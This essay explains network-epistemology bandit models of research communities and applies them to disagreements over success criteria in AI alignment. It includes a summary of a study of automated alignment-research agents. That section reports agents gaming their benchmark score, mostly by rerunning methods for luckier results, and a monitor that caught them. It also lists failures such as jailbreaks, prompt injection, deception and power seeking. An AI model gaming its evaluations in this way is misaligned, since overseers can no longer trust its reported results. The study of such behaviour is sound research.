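# Disagreement over what counts as success in AI alignment, and network models that assume everyone sees the same payoff

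## How bandit models describe a research community

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Researchers in the field have several rival methods for this and disagree about what would show that one works. Some rely on scores on standard tests, some on whether anyone has caught the system misbehaving, and some want confirmation from the system's internal workings. In a field called network epistemology, philosophers of science use mathematical models to study how a community of researchers chooses between rival methods. In the best-known models, scientists try methods, share their results with some of their colleagues and gradually settle on one method. These models assume that every scientist scores a given result in the same way.

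Philosophers have concluded from bandit models that a research community can sometimes do better when its members hear less about one another's results. Whether this is good advice depends on how the models represent a scientist's choice of what to work on.

### The bandit problem

A bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a machine with several arms. Each arm pays out with a fixed but unknown probability, which the gambler can learn about only by pulling that arm. The arm with the best record so far may just have been lucky, but pulling another arm to check costs money if that arm turns out to be worse. Statisticians became interested in the problem in the 1950s because doctors who run trials face it too. To compare two treatments, doctors need patients on both, but they want as few as possible on the worse one. Economists have since applied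 the problem to technologies, crops and drilling sites, as Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010) recount in *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink*.

In philosophy of science, an arm stands for a research method. The lecture slides *Communication and Diversity* (2014) give the example of a biologist studying animal behaviour who can use models from population genetics or game theory. A pull is one attempt to apply the method, and the payoff is how well the attempt went. The payoff varies between attempts, as it does with a slot machine, because data are noisy and scientists apply techniques imperfectly.

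The gambler needs some rule for turning a record of wins and losses into an expectation. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman uses the beta distribution for this in one of the central papers on the subject, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009). The distribution is a curve over all the success rates an arm might have, from 0 to 1, and the curve is higher where the agent finds a rate more plausible. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix its shape. They behave like successes and failures that the agent already had on record before the first trial, so that the expected success rate at the start is a / (a + b). After n trials with s successes it becomes

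$$\text{expected success} = \frac{a + s}{a + b + n}$$

Suppose an agent starts with a = b = 1, which makes every success rate equally plausible and gives an expectation of 1/2. She tries the arm ten times and succeeds six times. Her new expectation is (1 + 6) / (1 + 1 + 10) = 7/12, or about 0.58. This is slightly below the 0.6 she observed because it still partly reflects her starting expectation of 1/2. An agent who started with a = b = 100 and saw the same ten trials would only move to 106/210, or about 0.505. Given enough trials, the observed rate outweighs any a and b and the two agents end up with the same estimate, but this requires somebody to keep pulling the arm.

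### From one gambler to a community

The network version comes from economics. *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal 1998) models how people learn which of several options is best when they can watch some of the others who face the same choice. Zollman used this model to represent scientists. Each simulated scientist, or agent, occupies a point in a network, and a line between two agents means that each sees the other's results. In each round, every agent pulls the arm she currently thinks best and records the successes and failures. She then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of her neighbours, the agents to whom she has a direct line.

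Each agent gives her neighbours' results the same weight as her own. The agent who had six successes in ten pulls had reached an expectation of 7/12. If a neighbour pulled the same arm ten times and had only three successes, the pooled record is nine in twenty, and the agent's expectation falls to 10/22, or about 0.45. If she expects a rival arm to succeed half the time, she now switches to it, though she would have stayed with the first arm if she had seen only her own results.

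The agents are short-sighted, in that they never pull an arm that looks worse just to learn more about it. They also learn only from results, and infer nothing from a neighbour's choice of arm. In the working-paper version, *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), Bala and Goyal defend these restrictions mainly because they keep the mathematics tractable. Zollman thinks the short-sightedness is fairly realistic, because tenure, grants and prizes reward current success, and each member of a group would rather leave it to others to try the arms that look worse. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point out that such an agent, working alone, could not count on ever finding the best arm, whereas agents following some rules that keep them experimenting at a slowly falling rate do find it. Any exploration in these models therefore comes from the agents' different initial beliefs, which lead them to start on different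 arms.

Those differences do not last. Bala and Goyal proved that if all agents have the same preferences and a chain of neighbours connects every pair of them, they all get the same payoff in the long run. If one arm is better than the other, everyone ends up on the same arm, though the theorem does not establish which one.

### How a group loses the better arm

Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* opens with an example of four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who can each work on an established treatment whose success rate everybody knows or on a new one that may be better or worse. Work on the established treatment gives no information about the new one. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so C and D try it while A and B stay with the established one.

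The new treatment is in fact better, but an experiment on it can mislead. A discouraging result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Suppose both C and D get discouraging results, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so two multiply them by four ninths. When all four researchers see both results, even D's probability that the new treatment is better drops below one half. Nobody works on it in the next round, so no further evidence about it can arrive and the group never returns to it.

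Zollman notes that D would have carried on if she had not known of C's result. She would not have learned of it if, for example, the researchers sat in a ring in the order A, C, B, D and talked only to their neighbours. C and D would then talk only to A and B, who have nothing to report about the new treatment.

| Researcher | Belief at the start that the new treatment is better | After two bad results, when everyone sees everything | After two bad results, in the ring |
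|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the ring, D runs a second experiment. It has a 0.6 chance of going well, which would take her back to 0.66, and a 0.4 chance of going badly, in which case she gives up too. The chance that the ring abandons the treatment within two rounds is therefore 0.16 × 0.4, or 0.064, compared with at least 0.16 for the group that shares everything.

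Size alone does not remove the problem. Bala and Goyal describe an infinite line of agents who all begin by trying the better arm. Each agent sees the results of her two neighbours and of the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. Suppose the better arm succeeds with probability 0.6. If all five royals fail in the first round, every agent sees at least five failures and at most three successes, her own and her two neighbours'. Provided nobody began with more than about 0.69 confidence in the arm, they all abandon it at once and never return. The chance of all five royals failing is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 per cent, and it stays the same even though infinitely many people have tried the better arm and most of them succeeded. Without the Royal Family, the society settles on the better arm with probability 1. Choi, Goyal and colleagues, in *Learning in Networks*,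 later put human subjects into large networks and found that one with a Royal Family was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus. Their subjects saw neighbours' guesses rather than results, so the experiment supports the general worry more than Bala and Goyal's particular mechanism.

Zollman's simulations suggest that having many links, rather than a few prominent members, makes a network less likely to find the better method. He compared a ring (a "cycle"), a ring with one more visible member (a "wheel") and a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone else. He made the new method the better one, gave the agents random starting beliefs and ran each network 10,000 times. Agents in the cycle found the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. The complete network did worst even though none of its members is more prominent than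 the others. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links succeeded more often.

The more reliable networks were also slower. Complete networks that reached the right answer did so much faster than cycles, because a cycle delays encouraging results as well as discouraging ones. Among the six-agent networks, four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two, while the five fastest were complete or nearly so. The complete network made more errors than the most reliable one because its agents gave up the new method more readily. After disappointing results from the new method, about four times as many agents switched methods in the complete network. When only one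 agent was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have none left a round later.

Well-informed, sensible individuals can make a worse group, which can seem paradoxical. *Communication and Diversity* suggests that part of the conflict may come from judging individuals and the group by different standards. Agents count as rational if they choose the arm they currently believe is best, but the group counts as successful only if it ends up on the arm that is actually best.

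### Stubbornness and transient diversity

A community can also keep testing a good arm if some of its members are hard to persuade. In the beta rule, agents with larger a and b are more stubborn. Suppose two agents both expect a new method to succeed 60 per cent of the time and an old one 50 per cent, but for the new method one has a = 3 and b = 2 and the other has a = 300 and b = 200. Both then see the new method succeed in three of ten trials. The open-minded agent's expectation falls to 6/15, or 0.40, and she returns to the old method. The stubborn agent's falls to 303/510, about 0.59, so he keeps testing the new one, and everyone linked to him continues to see the results.

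Zollman tested this in the 2009 paper, where the agents know neither arm's success rate in advance. The two rates differ by only 0.001, each agent makes 1,000 pulls a round, and the simulation stops after 10,000 rounds. When he drew a and b at random between 0 and 4, the cycle again did best and the complete network worst. He then made the agents in groups of seven more stubborn by raising the upper limit for a and b. At a limit of 1,000, the results had hardly changed. At around 3,000, the three networks did about equally well, and beyond that the order reversed, with the complete network well ahead. Its members no longer gave up an arm after a short bad run, and they received enough evidence to correct one another eventually.

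The sparse networks got worse because an agent who is both stubborn and poorly informed does not see enough evidence to change her mind. Some members therefore stay on the inferior arm while others use the better one. Zollman concludes that with both safeguards together, diversity lasts indefinitely and the group fails to converge on the truth. He observed only that disagreement had not ended after 10,000 rounds. He replies that 10,000 rounds of experiments is already an extreme number to allow, and that a group still divided by then has failed.

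On this account, a community needs transient diversity, a variety of methods that lasts long enough for the community to find the best one and then ends. Having few links between members will provide this diversity, and so will having stubborn members. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea beyond science and argues that many things that help teams, including individual inertia, noisy communication and sparse networks, work by maintaining transient diversity.

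Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. Doctors in the nineteenth century proposed that bacteria caused it, and the main rival explanation was stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach in samples from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. According to Zollman, the study was so widely read and so convincing that almost everyone dropped the bacterial hypothesis until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980, eventually winning a Nobel Prize for their work.

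This may not be what happened. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the years before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a relative of it. If researchers had mostly abandoned the bacterial hypothesis already, Palmer's paper cannot have caused them to do so. The search leaves out papers in other languages and those not in PubMed, but it is better evidence than the received story ever had. Radomski and colleagues add that a replacement case would be hard to find, mainly because scientists who are too quick to reject a good hypothesis seldom all do so together, so the field usually stays split and a controversy follows. They also find the received story implausible because the wider a wrong result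 spreads, the likelier it is that somebody examines it critically. The model therefore shows that a community can lose a good arm through too much communication, but there is no confirmed instance of this in the history of science.

### When fewer links stop helping

The simulations cover a narrow range of cases. Zollman set one arm's success rate at 0.5 and the other's within 0.001 of it, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the 2007 model with other values. In groups of ten, with 1,000 pulls per agent per round and a worse arm that succeeded half the time, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was under 2 percentage points when the better arm's success rate was 0.51, and there was no advantage from 0.525 upwards. At those higher rates, both kinds of network found the better arm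 almost every time, but the cycle took longer.

Larger groups have the same effect, since more people produce more evidence per round. With 100 agents and Zollman's original gap of 0.001, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in 100 per cent. The complete network needed 20 rounds on average and the cycle 1,977. Few research communities would wait a hundred times as long for less than one extra percentage point of reliability. Smaller batches of data, by contrast, increase the benefit of sparse links, because small samples are misleading more often.

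Fewer links help when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods are nearly equal, there are few researchers and the samples are small. Rosenstock and colleagues find it strange to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They would prefer that scientists keep investigating methods that look unpromising, or that a field demand more data before it accepts or rejects a method. They also looked at a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents try the worse-looking arm a fixed share of the time. If that share is large enough, well-connected groups do better than sparse ones, though this difference also fades as the problem gets easier. Zollman's other main claim, that a community needs transient diversity, holds in all the models they discuss, which makes it much safer than his recommendation to communicate less.

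All these models, whether the network has many links or few, assume that an arm's success rate never changes. *Communication and Diversity* calls this implausible for research techniques. A new technique tends to improve as scientists learn to use it and computers get faster, and later its returns shrink as the easy applications run out. A community that judges a new technique by its first results may therefore underrate it, even when those results were typical of the technique at the time. Zollman acknowledges the limitation and leaves changing success rates to later work.

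### Alignment methods as arms

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. Examples include training a model on human ratings of its answers and training it to follow a written set of principles. In a bandit model, each method is an arm. A pull is a project in which a team applies the method to an AI model and tests the result, and the payoff is 1 if the AI model then behaves as intended and 0 if it does not. The agents are research groups, a link between two groups means that each reads the other's results, and a and b represent what a group believed about a method before trying it. Zollman's results depend on the fact that an arm nobody pulls yields no new evidence, and this carries over well to alignment research. A field that drops a good method after a few discouraging projects may never learn of its mistake. The assumption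 that each method has a fixed success rate is harder to defend, since a method that works on one generation of AI models may fail on the next. The mapping also requires someone to score each project 1 or 0 and every group in the network to accept that score.

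## What it takes for everyone to see the same payoff

In the simplest bandit models, the 1 or 0 that follows a pull is what the agent observes, what she passes on to her neighbours, what she wanted from the arm and her evidence about how good the arm is. The observable-payoff assumption is that each trial yields a visible result which all agents score and interpret in the same way. This assumption contains four claims, and a research community can satisfy some of them without the others. They look like a single claim because one number fills all four roles in the models.

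The general version of Bala and Goyal's model separates outcomes from rewards. An agent who takes action x observes an outcome y and receives a reward r(x, y). The function φ(y; x, θ) gives the likelihood of each outcome, where θ is the true state of the world, which nobody knows. In the medical example, θ determines whether the new treatment is better, y is the result of an experiment on it, and r is what that result is worth to the doctor. Each step of a round relies on a different part of the assumption that everyone sees the same payoff.

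| Step of the round | Claim it relies on | Form in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Each trial yields a visible result | The agent observes y |
| Exchanging | Results reach others intact | Each agent sees her neighbours' full history of actions and outcomes |
| Revising beliefs | All agents agree on what a result shows | One function φ for everyone |
| Choosing | All agents value a given result alike | One function r for everyone |

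The theorem that all agents in a connected network get the same payoff in the long run needs all four conditions. Bala and Goyal first show that an agent who keeps taking an action comes to expect its true payoff. They then show that anyone who observes her cannot settle on an action with a lower payoff. Since a chain of neighbours leads from every agent to every other, no agent can end up with a lower payoff than any other.

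### Dropping one claim at a time

Bala and Goyal allow for uninformative actions, such as a farmer's decision to plant no crop, but the payoff from these is the same in every state of the world, so there is nothing to learn. Harm arises when an arm's quality varies and nobody can see its results. If an agent starts with a = b = 1 and runs ten trials that she cannot score, she has nothing to add to her record, and her expectation stays at 1/2. The community may believe that it has tested the arm thoroughly when it knows no more than it did before the trials.

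Alignment research has a milder form of this problem. A team that trains an AI model to be honest may be unable to tell whether the model is honest or only gives honest answers when someone could check them. In that case the team cannot observe whether its method worked, so it records a success measure such as a benchmark score or an audit result. Suppose that every sound model passes a certain test and that a share q of unsound ones pass it too. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 1/q. If q is 0.5, the odds double. If q is 0.95, they rise by about 5 per cent, so the team learns very little from the result even though everyone can see it.

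Results can also change when agents share them. The agent from the earlier example, who had six successes in ten pulls, switched arms after a neighbour reported three in ten. If the neighbour had reported only the three successes, she would have seen nine successes in thirteen pulls. Her expectation would have risen to 10/15, or about 0.67, and she would have stayed with her arm. She would have calculated correctly, but from selectively reported data, and more neighbours reporting the same way would have pushed her estimate higher. Politi (2021), in *Formal models of the scientific community and the value-ladenness of science*, describes a network model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some agents seek the truth while others are intransigently biased and spread unreliable results. Politi does not count this as a model of differing values, because the biased agents are corrupting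 the evidence and have no legitimate standard of their own.

If agents value results differently, each agent i has her own reward function, rᵢ. Two agents can then agree about everything in the world and still choose different actions. Bala and Goyal remark in a note that their results still hold if the agents of each preference type form a connected network among themselves. This condition matters because agents pass on only the results of their own trials. Suppose P and R want the same thing from a method, Q wants something else, and the only route from P to R runs through Q. P finds an arm that would suit R very well. Q sees P's results but has no use for the arm and never pulls it, so R never hears of it.

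Economists have found that differing preferences can help or harm a group. Bala and Goyal, in *Conformism and diversity under social learning*, conclude that whether a society settles on one technology depends crucially on who interacts with whom and how much their preferences differ. Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, study agents who decide one after another. When links are few, diverse preferences harm learning, and it may help substantially if neighbours tend to have similar preferences. Cunha and Monte (2023), in *Diversity Fosters Learning in Environments with Experimentation and Social Learning*, study agents who repeatedly face a two-armed bandit and observe one another's actions. Such agents often stop experimenting too early or copy one another into a mistake, but with diverse preferences they learn completely in the limit. A plausible reason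 for the difference is that someone with other tastes is a poor guide to what you should choose, but keeps trying an option that everyone else would have dropped.

Agents who want the same thing may still disagree about what a result shows. In that case φ differs between them, and the same result produces different beliefs. In Zollman's example of the four medical researchers, D gave up the new treatment after seeing two discouraging results. Suppose she thinks instead that the experiments were too crude to tell a good treatment from a bad one, so a discouraging result had probability 0.5 either way. Her odds then don't change, and she stays at 0.66 and continues with the new treatment, although she has seen every result.

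This is different from the stubbornness that Zollman modelled, which enough trials can overcome. D would not change her mind after a thousand discouraging results of the same kind, because she does not think they bear on the question. The beta rule cannot represent such an agent. Its agents estimate how often an arm yields a 1, and a 1 is a success by definition, so no agent can accept the count of successes but dispute what it means.

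### The objection that the models fix one standard

Philosophers of science have criticised models of research communities for assuming a common standard of value. Bedessem (2018), in *The division of cognitive labor*, finds that all the main families of models assume that a community shares an objective fixed in advance, and that each available means has a utility expressing how well it serves that objective. Bedessem argues that much of science does not have this structure.

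Research objectives are nested, so the best division of labour depends on the level at which the modeller poses the problem. Suppose scientists want to treat a new bacterial disease and can look for a vaccine or an antibiotic. Finding a vaccine is itself an objective with several possible routes, some of which need a good technique for extracting proteins from bacteria. If the existing technique is poor, the vaccine routes look worse than the antibiotic, and a model would assign most researchers to the antibiotic. But if the choice is between the antibiotic and a better extraction technique, the technique may be the better choice, since it would help with several vaccines and with work in immunology and biochemistry. Bedessem thinks this undermines some of the advice modellers have given funders. Kummerfeld and Zollman, for instance, used a model to argue that funders should sometimes encourage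 risky science, but in their model each choice serves exactly one well-defined objective.

The same nesting occurs in alignment research. A technique for reading an AI model's internal workings may do little by itself to make the model behave well, so it would score badly as one arm among others. But other teams may need it to check their own methods.

Bedessem's other argument concerns subjects with many causes at different levels. Geneticists, neurobiologists and researchers who study social environments all investigate human behaviour, and each approach may capture part of the explanation. Their contributions depend on one another, so it makes little sense to assign each approach its own utility and look for the best. This argument is more damaging than the one about nested objectives, because complementary approaches are not rival arms, whereas nested objectives, as Bedessem accepts,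 call for several linked optimisation problems instead of one.

Politi traces the common standard to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn held that scientists share a list of values for judging theories (accuracy, simplicity, consistency, scope and fertility) but rank and apply them differently, so two competent scientists can prefer different theories. Politi objects that the formal models leave out moral and social values, which could influence such rankings. His example is a project to produce more food in a poor country. Scientists can either develop genetically modified crops or study the local land and improve farming methods, and all of them agree that modified crops have the better chance of success. Some still choose the farming methods because they fear that the crops would damage the soil, while others choose the crops because hungry people cannot wait. Scientists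 who agree on the probabilities therefore divide according to which risks they find worse.

Defenders of the models reply that these objections mistake what the models are for. Politi reports that the philosophers Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja regard them as formal tools that supplement other evidence in debates about science, and do not think the models need validating against data as a realistic simulation would. Šešelja describes their function as exploratory. On this view, Zollman's simulations show that sharing less can help a community under certain conditions, including a common standard. Modellers can add that some communities come close to having such a standard, such as farmers who compare crops by yield and doctors who compare treatments by how many patients survive.

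Politi answers that anyone who takes this line must give up, or at least weaken, the claim to advise on how to organise science, which several modellers make openly. He is right, because an exploratory model can show that something is possible, but somebody has to check that a particular field meets the model's conditions before telling it to share fewer results. Politi also doubts that programmers could easily build agents with moral values into these models. He may be right about agents who reflect on their responsibilities, but agents who rank the same results differently are much easier to build, because each only needs its own reward function.

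### Two methods and three measures

Suppose research groups share every result but have no common standard for success. They have applied two alignment methods, A and B, to many AI models and put each model through three checks. The benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. In the misbehaviour audit, testers try to provoke the model into doing something it should not do, and the model passes if they can't. In the interpretability check, researchers examine the model's internal workings for signs of the intended property. The pass rates in this example are invented.

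| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Misbehaviour audit | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Interpretability check | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A success criterion is a researcher's rule for deciding from the measures whether a method worked. One simple rule is to take a weighted average and require it to reach some bar. Write w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights that a researcher gives to the benchmark, the audit and the interpretability check, with the three adding up to 1. Method A then scores 0.70w₁ + 0.60w₂ + 0.40w₃, and its lead over B is

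$$0.15\,w_1 - 0.05\,w_2 - 0.20\,w_3$$

With equal weights, B leads by 0.600 to 0.567. If the benchmark has weight w and the other two measures split the rest equally, A scores 0.70w + 0.50(1 − w) and B scores 0.55w + 0.625(1 − w). A then leads when 0.15w is greater than 0.125(1 − w), or when w exceeds 5/11 (about 0.45). A researcher who gives the benchmark a weight of 0.6 puts A ahead by 0.62 to 0.58.

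If both researchers set the bar at 0.59, the one with equal weights records a payoff of 0 for A and 1 for B, and the one who favours the benchmark records the reverse, even though they agree on every figure in the table. If they tell each other only which methods succeeded, neither can use the other's report, because adding a neighbour's successes to one's own makes sense only if both people count the same things as successes. If they exchange the pass rates, each can apply her own weights to the other's data. Bala and Goyal's agents do something equivalent, since they see one another's outcomes, not just rewards.

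Some reasonable criteria are not averages. A researcher who judges each method by its weakest result would choose B regardless of anyone's view of benchmarks, because B's weakest result is 0.55 and A's is 0.40.

### Aims, evidence and trust

We cannot infer a researcher's reasons from her weights. Suppose three researchers, Ines, Marek and Tove, all ignore the interpretability check and give the other two measures a weight of one half each. All three then score A at 0.65 and B at 0.60, and they argue against a colleague who weights the three measures equally and prefers B. An observer would see the three as one camp, even though each has a different reason for ignoring the interpretability check.

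Ines and the colleague have different underlying outcomes in mind when they ask whether a method worked. Ines wants an AI model that does its tasks without misbehaving, and she does not mind how it does this internally. She might accept that the interpretability check is perfectly accurate and still give it no weight, because it measures something she did not ask for.

Marek wants exactly what the colleague wants but thinks that the check cannot detect it. Let U be 1 if a given AI model really has the intended property and 0 if it does not. What each person thinks a pass shows depends on how likely she or he thinks a pass is in each case. The ratio of the two probabilities is the diagnosticity of the result:

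$$L_i = \frac{P_i(\text{pass} \mid U = 1)}{P_i(\text{pass} \mid U = 0)}$$

The subscript i indicates whose probabilities they are. The colleague thinks 90 per cent of sound models and 30 per cent of unsound ones pass, so her ratio is 3. If she starts at even odds, one pass raises her probability that the model is sound to 0.75, and a second, independent pass raises it to 0.90. Marek thinks 90 per cent of models pass whether they are sound or not, so his ratio is 1. If he also starts at even odds, he stays at 0.50 however many passes he sees.

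Tove agrees with the colleague about the aim and the check, but she distrusts the team that ran the check. The team also developed method B, and she thinks it would have reported a good figure for B whatever it found. A milder suspicion would still weaken the evidence. Suppose she thought the team was equally likely to be honest or to always report passes for its own method. The probability of a reported pass would then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95 for a sound model and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65 for an unsound one. The ratio is about 1.46, so a reported pass would raise her probability that the model is sound from 0.50 to 0.59, while the colleague's would rise to 0.75. Ten reported passes would raise hers only to 0.57, because a dishonest team would also produce an unbroken run. Ten passes in her own laboratory would leave her almost certain that the model was sound.

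Different things would change their minds. Tove needs someone she trusts to repeat the check. Marek already believes the figures, so he would regard that as a waste of time. He needs evidence about the check itself, such as an experiment in which researchers build AI models with hidden faults and see whether the check finds them. Neither would change Ines's mind. The colleague could only try to persuade her that the internal workings matter, perhaps because they affect how the model will behave in situations that the other two measures do not cover. If Ines accepted that argument, their dispute would turn out to have been partly about evidence.

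Disagreements about aims can also pass for disagreements about evidence. Politi reviews an argument, which goes back to C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner in the mid-twentieth century, that evidence alone never settles whether to accept a hypothesis, because it also matters how bad it would be to get it wrong. Suppose two researchers both put the probability that a method worked at 0.8. Someone who minimises expected harm should accept that it worked only if this probability exceeds

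$$\frac{\text{cost of wrongly accepting}}{\text{cost of wrongly accepting} + \text{cost of wrongly rejecting}}$$

A researcher who thinks the two errors equally bad sets the threshold at 0.5 and concludes that the method has succeeded. One who thinks trusting a faulty method is nine times worse than discarding a good one sets it at 0.9 and concludes that the method has not yet succeeded. She will probably say the evidence is too weak, although she and the first researcher agree exactly on how strong it is. Heather Douglas, another philosopher whose work Politi discusses, extends the argument to earlier stages of research, such as choosing a level of statistical significance or deciding how to classify an ambiguous observation. In a misbehaviour audit, somebody has to decide whether a doubtful answer counts as misbehaviour, so the pass rate may already reflect part of the disagreement over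 how bad each error is.

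## Benchmark scores and the absence of observed misbehaviour as signs of success

Alignment researchers judge methods by benchmark scores and misbehaviour audits. Those who rely on benchmarks compare a model's scores before and after applying a method, and infer from a rise that the method improved the model's behaviour. Those who use audits measure how often a model misbehaves when testers give it the chance, and infer from a low rate that it would seldom misbehave in ordinary use. Critics mostly accept the measurements but reject the conclusions drawn from them.

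### Alignment research by automated agents

A study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how much researchers can do once they accept benchmark scores as the measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that AI agents had devised training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. The agents worked on one failure at a time, and each failure had a test benchmark that the agents never saw.

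| Failure | What the model does wrong | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | New dataset in which the user keeps pushing back |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in data or a tool's output | Tasks in which the model acts through software tools |
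| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for a needless advantage | Unseen games from a benchmark the agents optimised |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it has privately shown it takes to be false | New dataset with other incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
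| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases under another regulation, from a benchmark the agents optimised |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each iteration, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. Other AI models checked that the code matched the description and did not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one H200 graphics processor.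 A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other four agents could read it.

Three to five benchmarks went into the score for each failure. For each benchmark, the program computed how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven results. Closing half the gap on each of three benchmarks gives 0.5, but closing 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of it gives about 0.36, even though the ordinary average is the same. A method gets zero if any benchmark score doesn't improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following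 instructions.

By this measure the agents made progress on all ten failures. That would prove little by itself, since the agents were optimising those benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the gains carried over. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the original model for all ten failures. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another and a judge model scores the conversation. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. When agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

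Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. The agents also cost less, at roughly $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

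Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. Researchers at leading companies might also have produced stronger ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. Agents did about as well in a further 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

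### Why an objective score made this possible

Across all their runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could have assessed one by one. A program scored each attempt, so an agent could drop a bad idea and start on the next without waiting for a person to judge the result. Chen and colleagues contrast this with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, which have no such score and where a human judge might miss an agent's mistakes. They conclude that automation may soon be practical for failures that researchers already know how to measure. The agents could not work on a new or rare failure that had no benchmark.

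The study comes close to a bandit model in real life. Five agents tried methods, saw one another's results and accepted the same payoff, because Chen and colleagues had built it into the software. Sharing results seems to have helped. When Chen and colleagues shut the agents' forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run. The agents also tended to converge on whatever approach dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues ran two more searches that accepted only methods a judge model rated as novel. The winning method for power seeking did much better under Petri than the winner from the ordinary search, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse.

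An agent that can optimise a score can also try to cheat. A monitor read the agents' records and reasoning afterwards, and cheating was confirmed in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier result. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

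The capability check was fairly loose because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

In a test of the approach on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the best version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the agent was optimising the model's Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer the independent check it had been for the smaller models.

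### What safety benchmarks measure

A long-standing objection is that a safety benchmark may mainly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on several dozen models. It combined each model's results on twelve ability tests into a single capability score, weighting the tests to account for the most variation between models. It then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. This correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

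Scores on two popular tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences correlated closely with general capability, at 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous answers. The average correlation between two ability tests was 0.68, so MT-Bench correlated with general capability at least as closely as ability tests do with one another. Ren and colleagues feared "safetywashing", in which a company trains a larger model and presents the higher score as progress on safety.

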